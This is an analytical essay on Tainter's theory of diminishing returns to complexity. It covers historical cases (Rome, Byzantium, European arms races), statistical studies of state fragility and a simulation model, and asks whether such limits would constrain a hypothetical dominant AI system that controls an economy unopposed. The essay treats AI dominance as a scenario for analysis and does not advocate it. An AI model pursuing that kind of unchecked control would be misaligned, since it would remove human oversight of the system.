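# Diminishing returns to complexity and whether they would limit a dominant AI system

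## What are diminishing returns to complexity?

A society has diminishing returns to complexity when each added layer of organisation tends to bring less benefit for the resources it uses than the layer before. The idea comes from archaeology. Joseph Tainter used it in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) to explain why societies as different as the Western Roman Empire and the Classic Maya collapsed. He argued that societies respond to problems by adding officials, rules, soldiers and specialists. Over time these additions use more resources and achieve less, until the society collapses after a drought or an invasion that it would have survived generations earlier.

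Would diminishing returns to complexity limit an AI system that ran an entire economy and that nobody could resist? The resources it needed to organise itself might eventually limit it, or thinking might take a machine so few resources that the limit never mattered. Few authors have written about diminishing returns and AI together, so most arguments on either side are inferred from work on ancient states, research laboratories, planned economies and teams of software agents.

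### Complexity, cost and collapse

Tainter defines a society's complexity as how many different parts and roles it has and how tightly it organises their behaviour. A hunter-gatherer society has a few dozen distinct social roles at most, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations. Societies also differ in how many kinds of objects they have. Tainter cites the anthropologist Julian Steward's comparison between the 3,000 to 6,000 cultural elements that early fieldworkers recorded among the native peoples of western North America and the more than 500,000 types of artefact that US forces landed at Casablanca in the Second World War.

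Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* notes that Tainter uses the word "complexity" "pretty loosely", to cover farming, fuel extraction, research and education as well as government. This makes the theory hard to test. There is no common unit for adding the complexity of an irrigation canal to that of a tax office, so historians can describe a society's complexity but can hardly measure it.

Every increase in complexity requires energy, labour, money or time to create the new arrangements, maintain them and replace them (Tainter 2006, *Social complexity and sustainability*). Before fossil fuels, this mostly meant that people worked harder.

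Tainter uses "collapse" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean a rapid, significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. "Established" means that the society had held that level, or had been growing towards it, for more than one or two generations, and "rapid" means a few decades at most. The Carolingian Empire's complexity was not established in this sense, so Tainter treats its end as a failed attempt at empire-building. He calls slower or milder losses weakness and decline. The definition doesn't require mass death or even hardship. Tainter thinks collapse could leave many people better off if they had been paying heavily for a government that did little for them.

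### Four propositions

Tainter builds his explanation on four claims:

1. Human societies are organisations for solving problems.
2. Their social and political systems need energy to keep going.
3. More complexity means a higher cost per head.
4. Spending on complexity to solve problems often reaches a point where the marginal return declines.

The marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit of investment. The fourth claim provides the explanation, and the first three support it. Tainter borrows it from economics, where the law of diminishing returns is among the best-established laws, but he concedes that the match is inexact. The textbook law describes adding more of one input, such as workers, while another, such as land, stays fixed. A society can change all its inputs at once, so its returns don't logically have to fall, and the "often" in the fourth claim needs evidence.

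Some of that evidence comes from farming. Tainter reports that in northern Greece, labour applied at about 200 hours per hectare a year is roughly fifteen times as productive as labour applied at 2,000 hours. (This must refer to the yield of one more hour. If it were the average yield per hour, a farmer working 2,000 hours would have a smaller harvest, but Tainter says the harvest is larger.) Returns to schooling also diminish. In the Soviet Union in 1924, S. G. Strumilin found that the first two years of education each raised a worker's skills by 14.5%, the third by 8%, and the fourth to sixth by only 4 or 5% each. Tainter sees the same pattern in scientific research.

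His explanation for the pattern is that people who have a choice first try the solutions that take the fewest resources. They dig the shallow ore, farm the good land and teach the broadly useful skills, and turn to more demanding options when these run out. The next problem of the same kind therefore takes more resources to solve than the last one did, even if nobody has made a mistake.

Tainter (2011), in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, argues that problems force people to add complexity, even when the returns are falling, and that they must then find more resources to support it. This reverses the idea that societies grow complex because they are already rich. For example, a region short of food builds irrigation works. The works need overseers, who need to be fed, so farmers must grow more. Canals and full granaries are worth stealing, so the region raises an army, which requires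 taxes, tax collectors and some means of making people pay. Each step is a reasonable response to an immediate problem and builds on what is already there, but nobody chose the overall level of complexity that results.

Much of this spending only restores the harvest or the frontier to where it stood before the trouble began. Nor can a society simply stop growing at its most efficient size, because droughts and hostile neighbours keep arriving, and a dense farming population cannot move away from them as foragers could. Tainter adds that the benefits of complexity tend to go to the people at the top of a hierarchy and the burdens to the people at the bottom, where decision-makers do not see them, so those burdens do not restrain growth.

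### The curve

Tainter illustrates his argument with a curve that plots total benefit against the level of complexity. The curve rises, starts to flatten, peaks and then falls. Three points on it are easy to confuse but have quite different consequences. Let B(C) be the total benefit at complexity C, B′(C) the marginal return, and k the cost of one more unit of complexity, held constant for simplicity.

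Marginal returns start to fall where the curve is steepest, at the maximum of B′(C). Beyond that point, more complexity still brings more benefit, but each addition brings less than the last. Tainter argues that a society becomes increasingly vulnerable from this point on.

As complexity increases further, B′(C) falls to k. At this point, one more unit of complexity adds exactly as much benefit as it costs. Each unit after that adds less than it costs, although total benefit is still rising. Tainter does not mark this point because he draws no line for cost, but the point follows from ordinary economics. A government with perfect information would stop adding complexity there.

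Total benefit peaks where B′(C) reaches zero. Past the peak, more complexity reduces total benefit, even before subtracting the resources it uses. Tainter marks the peak and a later point where complexity is higher but benefit has fallen back to its level at the curve's first bend. A society at that later point is in serious danger of breaking up, because its provinces and classes can see that they would do better on their own.

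Falling returns can lead to collapse through secession or through the loss of reserves. A society that spends more and more on organisation uses up its spare capacity and stored surpluses on everyday needs, and then has to meet a war or a crop failure out of current income. If it survives, it is weaker when the next shock comes. Tainter concludes that collapse becomes a matter of probability, because given enough time, a shock too large to absorb will come.

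An energy subsidy can postpone this. It is any new supply of energy or wealth, such as coal or conquered treasure, that supports complexity a society could not otherwise sustain. Returns rise for a while, then begin to fall again from a higher level. Tainter (1996) argued in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* that a problem-solving system must, in the long run, either receive ever larger subsidies or collapse. By 2006 he had added deliberate simplification as a third outcome, with the Byzantine Empire as his example.

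### A worked example

A hypothetical state can set up as many as five layers of administration, each costing 12 a year. The first adds a benefit of 50, the second 30, the third 15 and the fourth 5. The fifth interferes with the others and reduces the total benefit by 5.

| Layers | Benefit added by the last layer | Total benefit | Total cost | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 12 | 38 |
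| 2 | 30 | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| 3 | 15 | 95 | 36 | 59 |
| 4 | 5 | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| 5 | −5 | 95 | 60 | 35 |

Marginal returns fall from the second layer onwards, but the second and third layers are still well worth having. The fourth costs 12 and adds only 5, but total benefit still rises to 100, so ministers who looked only at results would call it a success. The fifth layer reduces total benefit to 95, the same as with three layers, but the state now pays 60 instead of 36.

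Suppose the state needs 55 to survive a shock and can draw only on its net surplus. It survives with 4 to spare if it has three layers, but falls 3 short if it has four. It becomes vulnerable while its total benefit is at its highest, which is why a state can look most accomplished shortly before it fails. Tainter (2014) argues more generally in *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience* that resilient societies need problem-solving capacity in reserve.

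A state with a single layer has a surplus of 38 and would also fail, so simplicity alone does not protect a state. Complexity as a whole can still be worth its cost when total benefit is falling. At five layers, the state still gets a benefit of 95 for a cost of 60. Tainter blurs this distinction in his 2006 essay, where the caption to his curve describes costs as exceeding benefits past the peak. That may be true in a given case, but the curve cannot establish it because it has no cost line.

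### A dominant AI system

A dominant AI system is one AI system, or many copies acting as one, that directs an economy and faces no rival able to resist it. None exists today. The nearest established idea is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. Bostrom's term is broader and would include a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. Tainter is relevant to a dominant AI system because running an economy is a much larger job than enforcing a few rules.

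Some forecasters take seriously the possibility of "many copies acting as one". In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. A dominant system would be the same scenario with one mind instead of ten.

As complexity takes more resources to maintain, it could slow a dominant AI system's growth, limit its size or how much it controls, or, at the strongest, cause its collapse. These effects require very different evidence, but evidence for slower growth is often presented as evidence for collapse. Slower growth requires only that marginal returns fall. A limit requires a point where further organisation uses more resources than it brings in, and the system must either stop there or be unable to get past it. Collapse requires the system to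 overshoot that point, run down its reserves, meet a shock it lacks the resources to handle, and then lose its organisation quickly.

A dominant AI system would plausibly face the diminishing returns to complexity that Tainter described in human societies. Applying his argument to a machine is an inference, but little in his four propositions depends on the administrators being human. A system that ran an economy would face an endless supply of problems, need energy to deal with them, and presumably use the easiest solutions first. Tainter also holds that complexity requires increasing resources whatever type of energy a society uses. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) applies his theory to digital infrastructure, which an AI system would also depend on. It finds diminishing returns in the mining and energy production behind that infrastructure, which leave it exposed to shocks such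 as a water shortage or a break in a critical supply chain. Bostrom, who thinks a singleton more likely than not, accepts that extra layers of bureaucracy would be a substantial burden for some types.

The first argument that AI could escape diminishing returns is that machine reasoning would cost far less than the human administration, analysis and research it replaces. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company that replaces 30,000 middle managers with copies of its chief executive, who share the same aims and pass knowledge to each other almost without loss. This would remove much of what makes a large organisation expensive, though Patel is only 25% sure that the sketch is roughly right. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue more formally that powerful AI makes central coordination more feasible, because it can write down local knowledge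 that used to stay in people's heads and can process far more of it. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid and inefficient as large human bureaucracies. In the five-layer state, cutting the cost of a layer from 12 to 4 makes the fourth layer worth having and raises the surplus there from 52 to 84, enough to absorb the shock of 55. The fifth layer would do harm even if it cost nothing.

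## How well does history support the theory?

Rome, Byzantium and early modern Europe all had to spend more and more on defence, but only the western Roman Empire collapsed. Byzantium simplified its government and recovered. The European states kept growing more complex, with help from their colonies and later from fossil fuels. Tainter uses these three cases to illustrate what can happen when returns to complexity diminish.

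The historical cases show that the cost of defending a state can rise until the state can hardly pay it. They are weaker evidence that diminishing returns caused the increase, because plague, civil war and stronger enemies raised costs at the same time.

### Rome

Rome gained the most from a conquest at the start, when its army seized the surplus that the conquered people had accumulated. It then had to pay to administer and defend the province, perhaps for centuries, from taxes on each year's harvest. Those taxes barely covered ordinary administration, so a war could leave the treasury without enough precious metal to pay its bills.

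In AD 64 Nero had a war with Parthia to pay for and a capital to rebuild after the Great Fire. He cut the silver content of the denarius, the main silver coin, from 98% to 93%. Later emperors made further cuts, and after two centuries the currency was worthless and the government was insolvent.

Between 235 and 284 the Roman empire had 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers. Foreign and civil wars devastated the frontier provinces, and in the 260s the empire shrank to Italy, the Balkans and North Africa. It recovered, but was now much more expensive to run. The emperors Diocletian and Constantine doubled the army and enlarged the administration. To pay for this they raised taxes, conscripted labour and dictated people's occupations. Each village was liable for its members' taxes, and sometimes for those of another village. The two emperors never managed to stabilise the currency,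 and the government refused to accept its own coins as payment for taxes.

All the extra spending since Diocletian went on keeping what the empire already had, and Tainter argues that this defence gradually shrank the tax base that paid for it. Plagues had reduced the population in the second and third centuries, and heavy taxes kept it from recovering. Peasants abandoned poor land or fled to the protection of rich landowners, and by 400 about 20 senatorial families owned most of Gaul and Italy. The government came to rely almost entirely on Germanic troops. In 476, when it could no longer pay them, they overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

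However, spending more to keep the same territory does not prove that marginal returns fell. Suppose a state spends 10 on an army that protects an income of 100. Its neighbours then unite, and it must spend 20 to protect the same 100. The ratio of benefit to cost falls from 10 to 5. But if the state would have lost everything without the second 10, that spending saved 100, and its marginal return is as high as ever. The greater threat has shifted the whole curve relating benefit to spending, rather than moving the state along it to a flatter part.

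Tainter claims that the benefit/cost ratio of imperial government declined, but the larger army may still have been an excellent investment, since the western empire lasted well over a century after the reforms. To show that marginal returns fell, a historian would have to know what each additional legion or tax office achieved against the enemies of the time, and the surviving records are nowhere near good enough for that.

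The coins are better evidence, because chemists can measure their silver content. That content indicates how short of money the government was, but not why. Disputed successions are one possible cause. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 rulers died violently, and repeated civil wars would have drained the treasury however efficient the administration was. Debasement on its own is also a poor warning sign of collapse, since Nero debased the coinage more than four centuries before the last western emperor fell.

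### Why did the eastern empire survive?

The eastern half of the Roman Empire went through the same reforms as the western half and survived the fifth century. By 541 it had grown strong enough for the emperor Justinian to conquer North Africa and most of Italy while paying for a huge building programme. If the complexity of the late Roman state caused the western collapse, it should have endangered the East too.

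Tainter attributes the difference to the East's success in developing its economy and making its army more effective. He could add that the East was richer, since it had Egypt, Syria and Palestine. The same administrative costs take up a smaller share of a larger income, so two equally complex states can have very different reserves when a shock comes.

This reply is consistent with the theory, but it uses complexity to explain only why both halves of the empire were under strain. Wealth explains why only one collapsed. Geography also helped the East, because the straits at Constantinople shielded its richest provinces from the peoples who crossed the Danube. The reply also makes the theory harder to refute. Unless someone measures returns independently of whether the state survived, a historian can always say that a surviving state must have been getting better returns.

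### Byzantium

Bubonic plague reached the Mediterranean in 541 and killed between a quarter and a third of the population, including many of the eastern empire's taxpayers. Early in the seventh century the Slavs and Avars overran the Balkans, and the Persians took Syria, Palestine and Egypt. The emperor Heraclius halved military pay in 616, debased the currency, and eventually beat the Persians, but the 26-year war only restored the borders of a generation earlier. Arab armies decisively defeated the exhausted empire in 636, and it lost its wealthiest provinces for good.

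Around 659 the government halved military pay again, to a quarter of its old level, and could not afford even that. It therefore gave soldiers land in return for hereditary military service. The soldiers produced their own food, so the treasury had to collect and pay out far less money. The government also merged provincial civil administration into the army. Tainter thinks the soldiers also fought better, because they were defending their own farms and families. The empire regained Greece and the southern Balkans in the eighth century and nearly doubled in size after 840. By the early eleventh century it reached the Danube again.

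Byzantium is the closest of the three cases to an experiment, because its government removed layers of organisation and its defence eventually improved. Rome's history shows rising costs, which have many possible explanations. Like Byzantium, the hypothetical state in the previous section benefits from simplifying. Its surplus rises from 35 to 59 when it goes from five layers of administration to three.

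But the recovery was slow, and other things changed too. An Arab force besieged Constantinople for over a year in 717 and 718, almost 60 years after the pay cut, and the city escaped only because the Byzantines ambushed the besiegers' reinforcements. The empire's greatest gains came in the ninth to eleventh centuries, when its main rival, the Abbasid caliphate, was breaking up. Historians also disagree about the land grants. Warren Treadgold dates them to a single reform, while John Haldon thinks soldiers acquired land gradually, which would suggest that the simplification was improvised rather than planned.

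Tainter's decision not to count this as a collapse is also open to question. The cities of Anatolia shrank to fortified hilltops, few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic, and writers produced little except lives of saints. That is a large loss of established complexity, and much of it was rapid. Tainter calls it simplification because the state survived and deliberately chose what to cut. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the difference between his first two outcomes, collapse and simplification, depend partly on who was in control while complexity fell.

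### European arms races

In an arms race, each side soon copies the other's improvements, so both spend more without gaining a lasting advantage. In the fifteenth century, siege guns made stone castles obsolete. Engineers responded with low, thick walls and angled bastions, which worked but were ruinously expensive. Siena built them to defend against Florence, but ran out of money for an army and lost its independence.

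Tainter gives figures for the rising cost of war. Several states' armies grew tenfold between 1500 and 1700, though war on land had largely reached a stalemate. The warship *Great Michael* cost James IV of Scotland almost half a year's income. The cost of putting a soldier in the field rose by 500% in the decades before 1630. Interest on war loans rose from 18% in the 1520s to 49% in the 1550s, and Spain's debts grew by 3,000% in the century after 1556.

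Tainter credits ingenuity, which competition encouraged, and luck for these states not collapsing as Rome did. Europeans found other continents to exploit and later learned to use fossil fuels. These energy subsidies were larger than any a Roman emperor could have found, and he thinks modern societies still depend on them.

The case fits his theory less closely than it first appears to. A fortress loses its value when the enemy buys bigger guns, and this would happen even if every new weapon were as easy to invent as the last. The falling returns came from rivalry, so they are weak evidence about a state with no rivals. The subsidies also don't match the strain very well, since Spain had American silver and still fell into debt, and coal became a major source of power long after the worst of these figures.

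Better public finance helped to fill the gap. By the 1750s the British government could borrow at under 4%, less than a tenth of the rate on war loans two centuries earlier. A permanent national debt and taxes administered by professional officials made the state more complex, but they also made war much cheaper to finance. Tainter himself lists new technology and the development of science among the results of European competition. Counting them as benefits would raise the return on that military spending, perhaps by a great deal.

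Tainter treats these three outcomes (collapse, simplification, and growth sustained by new resources) as models for other institutions, and he considers simplification rare.

Because he chose one case for each outcome, the cases can't be used to estimate how often each occurs. They also leave few outcomes that could count against his theory. One would be a society that added complexity for centuries without new resources or simplification and stayed secure, and another would be a society that collapsed while its returns were still high. To recognise either, historians would need to measure complexity and its returns without using the society's eventual fate as evidence.

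### Can historians measure complexity and its returns?

Critics of the theory object that nobody has measured complexity or its returns independently. If a historian infers low returns from a society's collapse and then uses them to explain the collapse, the argument is circular. Army sizes and the silver content of coins avoid this problem, but they mostly measure costs, and only the government's.

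Complexity is easier to measure now than when Tainter wrote his book. The Seshat databank records features of past societies in a standard form. In 2018 Peter Turchin, Thomas Currie and colleagues used it to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years. They coded 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, infrastructure, writing and money. A single combination of these nine accounted for about three quarters of the variation between societies.

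This means the different parts of complexity usually rose together, so one score can rank most societies reasonably well. That partly answers the objection that irrigation canals and tax offices can't be measured in the same unit. But Seshat's score covers only how much organisation a society had, and there is no matching score for what that organisation achieved. Tainter's curve needs both, so two states with the same score could be at quite different points on it.

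Another Seshat study comes closer to testing for a limit. In 2020 Jaeweon Shin and colleagues found that societies tended to grow first in scale, then mainly in their ability to process information, through writing, records and money, and then in scale again. Past a certain size, further growth seems to have required better ways of handling information. The researchers suggest this could help explain collapses with no obvious outside cause, because a society might outgrow its ability to process information.

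That would be the kind of limit Tainter's theory implies, but some societies got past it. This gives some support to the view that cheap cognition could let a dominant AI system grow past the limits of human administration. The comparison is a rough inference, because writing and money spread over many centuries, and a society can grow larger without getting a better return on its complexity.

Turchin and colleagues used Seshat again in 2022 to test 17 possible causes of rising complexity. The best-supported explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. The military part fits Tainter's theory, since a neighbour's cavalry is a problem that a society must solve. The farming part fits less well, because Tainter argues that complexity usually comes first and forces people to produce more, whereas in this study farming productivity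 helped to predict later complexity.

### Were shocks enough, and were these collapses?

An invasion, a plague or a change in climate might bring down a state that was otherwise fairly sound. The historian Peter Heather explains the fall of the western Roman Empire largely by events beyond its borders. Germanic peoples had formed larger and stronger confederations, partly through contact with Rome, and the Huns then drove many of them across the frontier.

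Tainter answers that societies often survive such shocks, as Rome did in the third century, so an explanation must also cover why a particular shock was fatal. This is fair, but shocks differ in size, and some are too large to survive. Chance alone also ends many states. If every state had a constant 0.5% risk of ending in any year, about 63% would end within 200 years, although none had become weaker. The fact that states keep falling is therefore not, by itself, evidence for diminishing returns. Evidence that states grow more fragile over time would support Tainter's theory.

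Other critics doubt that many of the famous collapses were collapses. *Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, and Guy Middleton's *Understanding Collapse* (2017) both emphasise what continued. A dynasty or political system often ended while the people, their language and much of their culture carried on. Millions of people still speak Mayan languages, for example. Karl Butzer compared five Old World cases in 2012 and concluded that collapse has several causes and is rarely abrupt.

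The same event could also look very different from place to place. Luke Kemp, who researches collapse at the University of Cambridge, gave an example on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025). In a small town in Roman Britain, the soldiers, the coins, the bath houses and most of the Latin speakers disappeared within one lifetime. A peasant in Spain might have noticed only that the tax collector spoke a different language.

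The continuity of people and culture does little to weaken Tainter's theory, since he defines collapse as a loss of social and political complexity alone. Butzer's finding is a more serious problem, because Tainter's definition requires the loss to happen within a few decades. If most declines were gradual, most fall outside his theory.

### Do states weaken with age?

Historians can test whether states grow more fragile with age, without measuring complexity, by using survival analysis, a method from medicine and engineering. It estimates the hazard, h(t), which is the chance that a state that has reached age t will end in the following year. The hazard is constant if a state's risk of ending doesn't depend on its age, but it should rise if states tend to accumulate complexity and become more vulnerable as they do.

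The first large study of whether empires become more likely to end as they age was Samuel Arbesman's analysis of 42 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. It found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200, as Kemp (2024) describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different result with a much larger sample of 324 premodern states spanning five millennia. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. According to a summary on the website Resilience, the team found a similar pattern in a second sample of 291 polities from Seshat.

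The rise supports Tainter's theory, because something seems to make states more fragile in their first two hundred years. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, takes a view close to Tainter's in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). He says that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers", and that a state's internal dynamics determine whether they bring it down.

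The levelling-off is harder to reconcile with the theory. If old states kept adding complexity at ever worse returns, their risk should keep climbing, as it does for ageing humans, whose risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years. Perhaps the states that lasted had renewed themselves. According to the University of Exeter's announcement of the study, some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but they "had to reinvent themselves" to do it. Byzantium would be an example.

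There is also a purely statistical explanation. Suppose some states are sturdy and others fragile, and every state's risk of ending rises with age. The fragile ones mostly end early, so sturdy ones make up a growing share of the survivors. The average risk among survivors can then stop rising even though each state is still getting weaker. Researchers cannot tell from lifespans alone which explanation is right.

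A bigger difficulty is that the study counts very different events as endings. Its main source, the MOROS dataset, covers more than 440 states. Kemp, who compiled it and is one of Scheffer's co-authors, acknowledges that an end date may mark the failure of a whole society, a coup, a new dynasty or a change of constitution, such as Rome's change from republic to empire. He also acknowledges that the dates rest on rough agreement among experts, who often do not define what they mean by an end. In The Great Simplification, Kemp added that only a small part of the list consists of actual collapses. A coup can replace a dynasty and leave the state's administration intact, so the rising risk may mostly be the risk of rulers losing power.

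Kemp also left out 30 polities whose dates or status as states were too uncertain. They include the Maya, one of the best-known examples in Tainter's book.

Finally, the study does not identify a cause. Scheffer and colleagues list increasing complexity as one possible cause, along with environmental degradation, growing inequality and extractive institutions, but their table of start and end dates contains no information about any of these. The data support the claim that states become more vulnerable as they age, which is only part of Tainter's theory.

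### Kemp's rival explanation

Kemp prefers the last two mechanisms on that list. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) replaces "civilisation" with "Goliath", his name for a society built from hierarchies that people enforce with violence, such as master over slave and ruler over subject. He thinks Goliaths arose where people had resources that others could easily see, steal and store (above all grain), where a small group could monopolise the best weapons, and where the land made it hard to leave.

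Kemp argues that "diminishing returns on extraction" bring a Goliath down. As he explains it in The Great Simplification, power attracts more power, so elites take a growing share of wealth and labour. The elite also grows until too many people are competing for a limited number of high positions, which encourages corruption, coups and civil wars. Rulers look for new wealth by conquering more distant lands and working mines and fields harder, which costs more and yields less. They are protected from the consequences, so they have little reason to change course. Eventually a war, a drought or a disease causes the weakened Goliath to collapse.

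Much of the Roman evidence fits this account as well as it fits Tainter's. Early conquests paid for free grain in the city of Rome and let its citizens stop paying taxes. Later ones needed a bigger army and longer supply lines, and the silver mines in Spain seem to have been running out. Tainter himself reports that 20 families owned most of Gaul and Italy. Kemp also cites skeletons showing that people grew taller and had fewer bone lesions and less tooth decay after the western empire fell, as one would expect if the state had been taking more from them than it gave back. He concedes that part of the improvement came from the fall in population, which made labour scarce and raised wages, as it did after the Black Death.

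One of Kemp's figures weakens the case for inequality as the cause. He puts Rome's inequality at about three quarters of the possible maximum, where one person would take everything beyond bare subsistence. But he recalls a study of 48 historical societies in which the average was about the same. If Rome was no more unequal than usual, inequality alone does not explain why the western empire fell when it did, or why the eastern one survived.

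Separate evidence supports his point about decision-making. The archaeologist Peter Peregrine compared how ancient societies coped with large changes in climate and found that more inclusive ones did better. This suggests that resilience depends on who makes the decisions as well as on the resources needed to run the organisation. Computer simulation also supports a role for elites. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, all of the largest simulated empires fall because of population growth and competition for elite positions.

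Smaje (2026), in *Remember David*, admires Kemp's book but thinks it pushes its argument too far. Kemp contrasts grain, which tax collectors can see and store, with root crops, which are harder to seize. Smaje replies that states have for millennia used land and poll taxes, which don't require anyone to see the harvest, and that growing potatoes didn't free nineteenth-century Irish farmers from authority. Smaje thinks grain helped to create states mainly because it fed dense populations. Smaje also objects to treating rulers as little more than robbers. Tainter's theory is stronger on this point because it starts from the fact that governments often solve real problems.

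The two theories predict many of the same symptoms, including costly armies, exhausted mines and a final shock. They predict different outcomes for a large society with little inequality, which should still need more and more resources to run if complexity is the problem, but should last much longer if extraction is. Kemp suggests that the cities of the Indus Valley, one of which had perhaps 40,000 people, managed without rulers. But nobody can yet read the Indus script, so there are no readable records from which to work out what resources their organisation required.

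The disagreement affects how far either theory applies to a dominant AI system. Kemp's mechanism depends on people who compete for status and take wealth from those below them. Identical copies of an AI with the same aims might not compete in this way, but the people who owned or controlled the system could still use it to extract wealth from everyone else. Tainter's mechanism requires only that problems take more and more resources to solve, so it would apply even if every part of the system cooperated perfectly. These are inferences, since neither author's historical cases include anything like this.

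### How much confidence does the record warrant?

Most of this evidence comes from farming societies that lived close to subsistence. Roman farmers had to feed every extra official, and the harvest per farmer hardly rose from one generation to the next. In an economy where output per person keeps growing, the cost of government can rise for a long time without taking a larger share of output. The states Scheffer studied are all premodern too, although he warns that modern societies should not expect to be immune.

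Tainter has some industrial evidence. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers raised the annual yield per cow by 50%, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%. He also calculates that the productivity of US health care fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. Penicillin had needed no more than $20,000 of basic research, but the remaining diseases were harder to cure.

The health care figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it divides life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health. If a country doubled that share and raised life expectancy from 60 to 75, the index would fall by 37.5%, though many people would gladly pay that much for 15 more years of life. As with the Roman army, the ratio of total benefit to total cost can fall while the last unit of spending is still well worthwhile.

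The historical record gives good reason to believe that organisation tends to require more resources over time and that a government under repeated attack can use up its reserves. There is moderate evidence that states grow more fragile in their first two centuries. There is only weak evidence that diminishing returns to complexity, rather than inequality or stronger enemies, cause collapse. This is because the studies with large samples do not measure returns, and the collapses studied in detail have too many other possible explanations.

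There is no good historical evidence that collapse is inevitable. The eastern Roman empire outlived the western one by almost a thousand years, and *The vulnerability of aging states* reports that some states lasted for millennia. History therefore suggests that slower growth is the most plausible of the three possible limits on a dominant AI system. A ceiling is also possible, though some past societies raised theirs by handling information better. The fall of Rome is not enough reason to predict that such a system would collapse, and a more specific argument would be needed.

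## What does the mechanism look like as a model?

A simulation can leave out the other causes that make the historical cases hard to interpret. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2021) simulates a society whose only response to a shortage is to appoint another administrator. The early appointments raise output, but later ones lower it, until no workers are left.

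In the model, Tainter's mechanism can produce collapse without any other cause, but only if the society never cuts its administration. If administrators use almost no resources, the decline nearly disappears, though output still reaches a ceiling.

### The rules of the model

The society has 400 members, each standing for a long-lived source of labour such as a family line. Any two members have a lasting tie, such as a working relationship, with probability ρ. Everyone starts as a labourer and produces energy, which is the model's only currency. Each round has three steps:

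1. A random shock sets R, the share of the normal resource that is available. R is usually close to 1.
2. The society produces E = R(L + C^φ). C is the number of "coordinated" labourers, who have a tie to at least one administrator, and L is the number of labourers who have none.
3. If output per member is below a fixed minimum, one labourer becomes an administrator and stops producing. The post goes to the coordinated labourer with the most ties or, the first time, to the labourer with the most.

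The exponent φ is greater than 1 and measures how much administrators help. With φ = 1.05, 100 coordinated labourers produce about 126 units instead of 100. Returns diminish because a second administrator adds nothing to the output of a labourer who already has one.

The model measures complexity only by the number of administrators. That makes complexity easy to count but leaves out most of what Tainter means by the word.

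### A worked example

Let N be the number of members and A the number of administrators. A labourer has no tie to any administrator with probability (1 − ρ)^A, which gives two approximations:

L = (N − A)(1 − ρ)^A

C = (N − A)(1 − (1 − ρ)^A)

The table uses N = 400, ρ = 0.02 and φ = 1.05, in a round without a shock (R = 1).

| Administrators | Labourers without an administrator | Coordinated labourers | Output |
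|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 10 | 319 | 71 | 407 |
| 40 | 160 | 200 | 420 |
| 100 | 40 | 260 | 383 |
| 200 | 4 | 196 | 259 |

Each member has about eight ties, so the first administrator coordinates about eight labourers. Once there are 40 administrators, most of a new administrator's contacts already have one, so the appointment coordinates only about three more people. Once there are 100, a new appointment coordinates fewer than one more person. Every appointment, early or late, removes one labourer.

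Adding an administrator raises output most at around the eighth, by about 0.9 units, and the gain falls to zero at about the fortieth. Output already excludes what administrators would have produced as workers, so when it peaks, the benefit of one more administrator exactly offsets the loss of that person's labour.

The best number of administrators depends on how many people each one can reach. With more ties (ρ = 0.05), Schunck and colleagues put the best number at about 34, or 9% of the society.

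### Why doesn't the society stop at the peak?

The society appoints administrators when it is short of energy, whether or not another administrator would help. It needs at least 1 unit of energy per member, or 400 in total. With no administrators, it produces 400 only if there is no shock, so even a tiny shock leads to an appointment.

Most shocks are mild, taking less than 10% of the society's resource in about four rounds out of five. But at the peak the society produces only 420, so a loss of 5% is enough to cause a shortfall, which happens in about 47% of rounds. The society adds an administrator after each shortfall, although it already has as many as it can use.

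At about 82 administrators, output is back to 400. Beyond that point the society falls short even in a perfect round, so it appoints an administrator every round, and each one makes the next shortfall worse. By these approximations, the last labourer becomes an administrator after about 450 rounds. (The shortfall rates and round counts follow from the published equations, but the paper does not give them.) The simulated society lasts slightly longer because it appoints its best-connected members first, while the approximations treat everyone as equally connected.

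This society collapses because it keeps appointing administrators after they have stopped being useful and cannot send any of them back to work. Diminishing returns alone would not destroy it. If it stopped at 40 administrators, it would have a bad round about half the time but would carry on indefinitely.

The researchers chose this rule deliberately, citing Tainter's view that societies rarely simplify themselves and adding that power structures are much easier to create than to remove. Byzantium, however, is a counterexample to the rule. In a revised version with the same title, Schunck and colleagues (2024) conceded that the rule leaves collapse "hardwired into the system".

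The model also has no rivals, population growth or exhaustible resources. Leaving them out isolates the mechanism, but the model then cannot show how important the mechanism was in any real collapse.

### What makes the society last longer?

More effective administrators help the most. Raising φ from 1.05 to 1.10 lifts the peak from 420 to about 515 and cuts the chance of a shortfall there from 47% to about 2%. The society then makes its harmful appointments much more slowly. Schunck and colleagues found that with a high enough φ, the society can last a very long time, until an exceptionally large shock destroys it. The society also needs a minimum density of ties, because an administrator who knows few people can coordinate few people. Extra ties beyond that minimum made no difference to survival.

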